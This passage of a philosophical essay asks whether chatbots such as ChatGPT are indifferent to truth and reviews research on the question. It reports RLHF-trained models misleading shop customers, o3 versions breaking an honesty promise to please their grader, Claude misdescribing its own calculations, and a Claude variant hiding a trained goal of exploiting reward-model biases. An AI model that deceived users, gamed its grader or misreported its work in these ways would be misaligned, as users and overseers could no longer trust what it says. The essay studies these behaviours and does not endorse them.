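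Dennett's theory might still support saying that ChatGPT "wants" things, if describing it that way turns out to be useful. But the theory doesn't show that ChatGPT wants what a hard bullshitter wants.

### What users could be wrong about

ChatGPT is a hard bullshitter only if it intends people to misunderstand what it is doing. In their introduction, Hicks and his co-authors say that ChatGPT gives the impression of being concerned with truth. When they argue for hard bullshit, they say instead that it makes readers think a being with intentions and beliefs produced the text. The difference matters because a teacher who doesn't know where an essay came from may well think a person wrote it, while someone who opens ChatGPT to ask a question knows that it is a program. If everyone knows this, ChatGPT resembles the cowboy advertisement, which Hicks and his co-authors count as soft bullshit.

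One might reply that users know this and respond to ChatGPT as a person anyway, but strong feelings about a chatbot don't show that it has misled anyone about its nature. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, mentions people who use ChatGPT as a therapist and others who develop romantic feelings for AI products, but she also compares chatbots to fictional characters. Readers can weep over a character in a novel without believing the character is real.

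The impression that ChatGPT is concerned with truth is a better candidate for the deception that hard bullshit requires. A user can know that ChatGPT is a program and still suppose that its makers built it to give correct information, as they would a calculator. If that is false, the user is wrong about something close to what worried Frankfurt. Whether it is false depends on whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. Even if it is, its output is hard bullshit only if someone intended users to make this mistake.

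Hicks and his co-authors write that ChatGPT is trying to seem like something with an agenda, "when in many cases it does not" have one. But a thing without an agenda can hardly misrepresent its agenda. Even if pretending to have an agenda is a way of misleading people, anything that intends to keep up the pretence has that as its agenda. If ChatGPT has no agenda at all, it doesn't intend to mislead anyone, and any bullshit it produces is soft unless the designers' intention counts.

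### Motives and rewards instead of intentions

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks that recent accounts "jump too quickly" to the conclusion that language models are bullshitting, and that calling bullshit on a program requires understanding both how the program works and what bullshit is. According to a summary on the Ethical Psychology website, Tigard allows that the output may resemble bullshit, because it is produced without concern for truth, but denies that the models are bullshitters, because they lack the intentions and aims of Frankfurt's human bullshitters. This is a good reason to reject the charge of hard bullshit, but a weaker objection to the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks and his co-authors defined so that it does not require such intentions.

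In his Times Higher Education article, Routledge objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit collapses without an ulterior motive. He argues that the concept was a moral one, about people who pursue such a motive with no regard for truth or falsehood. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but isn't bullshitting. He thinks chatbots are similar because they have no motives that threaten the truth.

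The examples show that indifference alone is not enough for bullshit, but they may not show that the missing element is a motive. An actor may perform purely for money or fame and still not be bullshitting, seemingly because everyone knows it's a play. Routledge also acknowledges that chatbots have biases, some due to their owners' political influence, but replies that bias need not involve indifference to truth. That is true of a sincerely biased person, but it is less convincing when an owner adjusts a chatbot's answers to suit his politics whatever the facts are.

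Routledge also objects to the word "bullshit" on practical grounds. Hicks had hoped it would put students off using ChatGPT, but Routledge thinks it encourages universities to ban AI or design assessments that avoid it. He thinks they would do better to teach students how AI works and how to question what it produces.

Gorrieri, writing before Routledge, kept the ulterior motive without attributing it to the program. By her definition, a bullshitter has no regard for whether a statement is true, doesn't disclose this, and serves an ulterior motive. The motive can be someone else's. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator might be seeking votes for his wife, and a copywriter produces advertisements for a client's benefit. She argues that ChatGPT similarly serves OpenAI's interest in keeping people in the chat. When it ended a recipe by telling the user to enjoy their "flavorful Roasted Salmon",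 she thought it sounded like an advertising slogan.

To show ChatGPT's disregard for truth, Gorrieri asked it for the biggest single mushroom that ever existed. It described a 25-kilogram fly agaric in Australia, 1.75 metres across, but she says there is no record of it. When she asked again, it named an 11-kilogram beefsteak fungus. As for disclosure, she notes that by October 2024 ChatGPT's screen carried a notice that it "can make mistakes", with advice to check important information. She doesn't think this is enough, and suspects the notice was mainly meant to protect OpenAI from liability. She also points out that ChatGPT could give clearer warnings, since it readily lectured her about psychedelic mushrooms. Hicks and his co-authors could add that even the word "mistakes" implies that the program was trying to get things right.

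Her account handles the question of who has the intention better than theirs, but partly because its requirements are weaker. Failing to mention something is different from intending to mislead people about it, so output can meet all her requirements and still be soft bullshit by the three authors' definitions. The comparison with the copywriter is also imperfect, because a copywriter knows what the client wants and writes accordingly. And wanting to keep customers doesn't necessarily conflict with telling the truth, since a publisher of railway timetables keeps its customers by getting the times right.

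*The Polite Liar*, by Bentley DeVilling, removes motive from the account as well, describing the polite liar as "not a deceiver with intentions". DeVilling attributes the fault to the reward used in post-training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and DeVilling argues that they tend to prefer a confident, complete answer to one that admits uncertainty. Training on their choices then teaches the model to sound sure. DeVilling calls the result "pseudo-authority", in which an answer has the form of a justified claim but lacks the evidence for it.

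This explains how ChatGPT could mislead people about how well founded its answers are without anyone planning it. A user who is told that it is 3:47 in Tokyo will assume the program has access to a clock. If nobody intended that false impression, Hicks and his co-authors would have to call the answer soft bullshit, although it may mislead the user just as much as hard bullshit would.

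## Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth: arguments and measurements of 2025 and 2026

Hicks, Humphries and Slater based their claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth partly on what language models could do in 2024. They wrote that the models "are not designed to represent the world at all" and that attempts to correct them with real sources "have failed". They knew that OpenAI planned to train models to reason step by step, but doubted that this would completely solve the problem.

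The remark about sources is out of date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucinations. One of its examples suggests that reasoning helps too. The model DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

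Developers can also run a model's output through a separate checking program. Some AI-written mathematical proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects invalid ones. Such work passes Fisher's test, even if the model found the proof by guessing, because something in the process assesses the result for truth. But few of the questions people ask chatbots have a checker as strict as Lean.

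Models were still making things up in 2025 when nothing checked their answers. That May, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, and all three were wrong.

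### Judging the text instead of the speaker

The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to the 2024 paper in the same journal in April 2025. They agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but find it misleading to call models fine-tuned for correctness wholly indifferent to truth, because such models appear to track it. They also object to the comparison with human bullshitters, who could care whether a claim is true but don't, because it is highly contentious whether a language model could care. They think "hallucination" may still be a useful metaphor.

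Gunkel and Coghlan would rather define bullshit by flaws in the text, much as Cohen did, such as falsity, exaggeration and "damning shallowness". Wyatt, who sets out their reasons in his talk, uses two cases to show one advantage of this approach. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. In the second, he asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to review his draft as a tough referee would, and it finds significant flaws he had missed. Most people would call the first answer bullshit and the second helpful, but Hicks and his co-authors have to call both bullshit.

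Gunkel and Coghlan don't work out their alternative in detail, so Wyatt does. He starts from the philosopher Florian Cova's idea that bullshit is hot air, something that looks valuable until you inspect it. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles count as bullshit because they don't help him find real ones, while the referee's report does help him improve his draft.

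Wyatt's definition fits the two cases well, but it also covers honest mistakes. A doctor who examines a patient carefully and still gets the diagnosis wrong may not further any of the patient's aims, and it would be odd to call the diagnosis bullshit. Another problem is an example Wyatt takes from Cova, in which a waiter in Nice describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". Wyatt counts this as bullshit because it doesn't help the customer choose. But the customer can tell from it that the dish is seafood, which is some help.

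Routledge thinks that Gunkel and Coghlan, like Fisher and Tigard, either fail to address the 2024 argument on its own terms or address only part of it. That criticism seems fair for the output-based part of their reply. Redefining bullshit as bad text removes the distinction between soft and hard, since both are defined by what the speaker intends, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth.

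Their point about models trained for correctness does address the argument, but Hicks and his co-authors never denied that a bullshitter can be accurate. A student who cares only about marks will learn whatever answers the examiner rewards, whether they are correct or popular falsehoods. So a high score doesn't show that a model is concerned with truth. Better evidence would be whether its answers depend on what it takes to be true, and how it answers when the true answer isn't the one rewarded.

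### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the first of these. They use the 2024 paper's soft and hard categories but, unlike Hicks and his co-authors, are willing to treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They define a model's "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritises and its "effective belief" as how it internally represents reality.

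Their Bullshit Index compares a model's beliefs with its claims. To estimate a belief, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the probability it gives to the answer that a statement is true. They then record whether the model claims, when it talks to a user, that the statement is true. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation (spread) of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1.

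Suppose three speakers have the same beliefs about four statements:

| Statement | Belief that it is true | Honest speaker claims | Consistent liar claims | Indifferent speaker claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | false | true |
| B | 0.9 | true | false | false |
| C | 0.1 | false | true | true |
| D | 0.1 | false | true | false |
| r | | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

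The honest speaker's average belief is 0.9 for the statements she calls true and 0.1 for the others, a difference of 0.8. The spread is 0.4 and the square root is 0.5, so r is 0.8 / 0.4 × 0.5, or 1. For the liar, the difference is −0.8 and r is −1. The index uses the absolute value of r, so both speakers score 0, which matches Frankfurt's view that liars are also guided by the truth. For the indifferent speaker, both averages are 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1.

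The index also separates bullshit from honest error, because a model that faithfully reports false beliefs gets a low score. Such an error can be called a "hallucination", or at least a "mistake", which Hicks and his co-authors thought couldn't be said of chatbots.

But a high score doesn't prove indifference. Imagine a fourth speaker who wants to mislead people about B and C only. He says that B is false and C is true, and tells the truth about A and D. He makes the same claims as the indifferent speaker, so he also scores 1, although he consulted his beliefs every time. Real liars are usually selective in this way, since someone who lied about everything would soon be found out. A high score shows that a model's claims don't vary with its beliefs overall, but not why. The index also can't distinguish hard bullshit from soft, because it has no term for what the speaker wants the audience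 to think.

### Training a shop assistant to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), post-training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. They compared two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions of each trained for immediate user satisfaction. The models played an assistant in an online shop. A customer who could see only the prices of three items asked which of them had a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest item had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. Each of these three conditions had 1,200 scenarios, for a total of 3,600.

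Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had the feature in 87.5 per cent of cases where the feature was present, 20.9 per cent where the model had no information about it, and 11.8 per cent where it was absent. After RLHF, the figures were 97.8, 84.5 and 67.9 per cent. The results for Llama-2-7b were similar. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than it confused the model about them.

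This is good evidence that training can make a model more indifferent to truth, in the sense that its claims depend less on its information. It also counts against the view that everything a language model asserts is equally bullshit, since the same model's claims depended much more on its information before this training. They still depended on it to some extent afterwards, since the last three percentages differed. It is unclear how far the result extends to ChatGPT, because these were small models trained to give customers immediate satisfaction, and a developer who also rewards correct answers may get a different result.

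Liang and colleagues present this experiment as a study of roughly what Hicks and his co-authors call hard bullshit. The assistant's answers look like those of a salesman who wants to please, but a model could also give them if it had merely learned that "yes" earns a high rating. The bullshit would then be soft, because the model would not be representing what the customer thinks about its aims.

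They also counted four forms of misleading language:

- **Empty rhetoric** is flowery language without substance.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say".
- **Paltering** means using literally true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks.
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

Another language model, o3-mini, judged which answers contained them. In the shop, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8. The increases were smaller, about 4 to 10 per cent, on political questions and on BullshitEval, the team's collection of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. Paltering also became the most harmful form in the shop, where its effect on how badly customers chose nearly doubled.

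People found these categories hard to apply. In two studies of 1,500 people in total, agreement between participants was low (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although the judging model matched the majority in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. Paltering also fits awkwardly under a definition based on indifference, because misleading someone with true statements requires choosing them carefully. Someone who does this seems closer to Frankfurt's liar than to his bullshitter.

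Larger models also produced a good deal of this language, but often the prompts encouraged it. One BullshitEval prompt asks GPT-4o-mini to play a salesperson trying to sell a red car that misfires and has been in minor accidents. The model calls the car "definitely eye-catching", mentions both problems, and suggests that the engine may be an easy fix for someone handy. The agenda comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so if anyone intends to mislead the buyer, it is probably that person. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26 per cent in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to reason before answering didn't reliably help, and it increased GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric by 20.9 per cent.

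On BullshitEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on the Bullshit Index and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would make them almost completely indifferent to truth. I don't think these scores are strong evidence of that, because Liang and colleagues calculated them only from scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. An ideally honest assistant would admit the flaw every time, so its claims would never vary and the correlation used to calculate the index would be undefined. The paper also misreports some figures, since the correlations printed beside the two scores are ten times too large to produce them.

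### Guessing and declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues trace made-up answers to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones, rather than to a wish to please. They prove that under certain conditions, a model's error rate when producing statements must be at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

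The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also produce one word at a time, and that statistically, calling a model "autocomplete" means little more than that it does the same. This weakens the 2024 paper's inference about what ChatGPT is aimed at, which is based on how it produces text.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model should always guess, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors. With a threshold of 0.9, an error loses nine points. If a model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score for answering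 is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, which is worse than the zero it would get for "I don't know". Search doesn't remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Wyatt's talk uses a hypothetical model to show what this kind of training might do. The model is trained only on medical articles, and trained to answer every question directly. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings was born, it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model would not have this disposition if it were trained on a lot of early American history and answered only when it had the relevant information.

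Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. A student's bluff is hard bullshit if he wants the examiner to think he knows the answer. The scoring can produce the same behaviour in a model without any such intention, so by itself it supports at most the charge of soft bullshit. Even that charge is doubtful, because the scoring rewards only correct answers and so isn't indifferent to truth, though it ignores the difference between knowing and guessing. A model trained this way resembles a quiz contestant who guesses when she has to, except that she doesn't present her guesses as certain.

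Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether it is guessing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers and describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer unless something suppresses it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the circuit, so the model answers. The model declines when asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same kind of error can occur naturally if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

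This mechanism doesn't check whether an answer is true, so it wouldn't satisfy Fisher. But it does make the model more likely to answer when the model seems to have the information, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. It also makes some invented answers look like malfunctions, which is what the word "hallucination" suggests and what Hicks and his co-authors denied.

Anthropic's researchers do say that Claude was doing what Frankfurt "would call bullshitting" in another case. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. By contrast, when it solved a problem involving the square root of 0.64, they could see it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. Their method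 captures only part of what happens inside the model, so they could have missed a calculation, but that would not explain the backward reasoning as easily.

The cosine answer is closer to hard bullshit than an invented birthday is, because the model misdescribes what it did, but that doesn't show that it intends to mislead anyone. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had actually used one internal path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A false account of a cosine calculation could arise the same way.

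### Siding with the grader

The other test of concern for truth is what a model does when truth and reward conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a long course of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They tested whether these models acted on their beliefs about what earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their output.

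They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompted message or recognised a test. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

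A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on harmless matters such as quotation mark style. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

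These results support the defender's point about accuracy. The late version looked honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and mostly stopped looking honest when it believed otherwise. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. A model could similarly give correct answers only because graders reward them. This is still a hypothesis about ChatGPT, because the experiment tested unfinished versions of one model and concerned a promise rather than ordinary factual questions.

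The experiment also bears on hard bullshit. The earlier argument from function lacked evidence of an inner state that represents a goal and guides behaviour. In the experiment, changing what the model believed about the grader changed its behaviour, roughly as we would expect if it had the goal of satisfying the grader. If users take such a model's answers as an attempt to inform them, they are wrong about its agenda. Hard bullshit also requires that the model intend to mislead them about that agenda, and Højmark and colleagues didn't test for that.

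Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that comes nearer to hard bullshit. Researchers trained it to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score answers during training, and it was reluctant to reveal this goal when they asked about it directly. That looks much like concealing an agenda, but the researchers had set out to create a model with a hidden goal.
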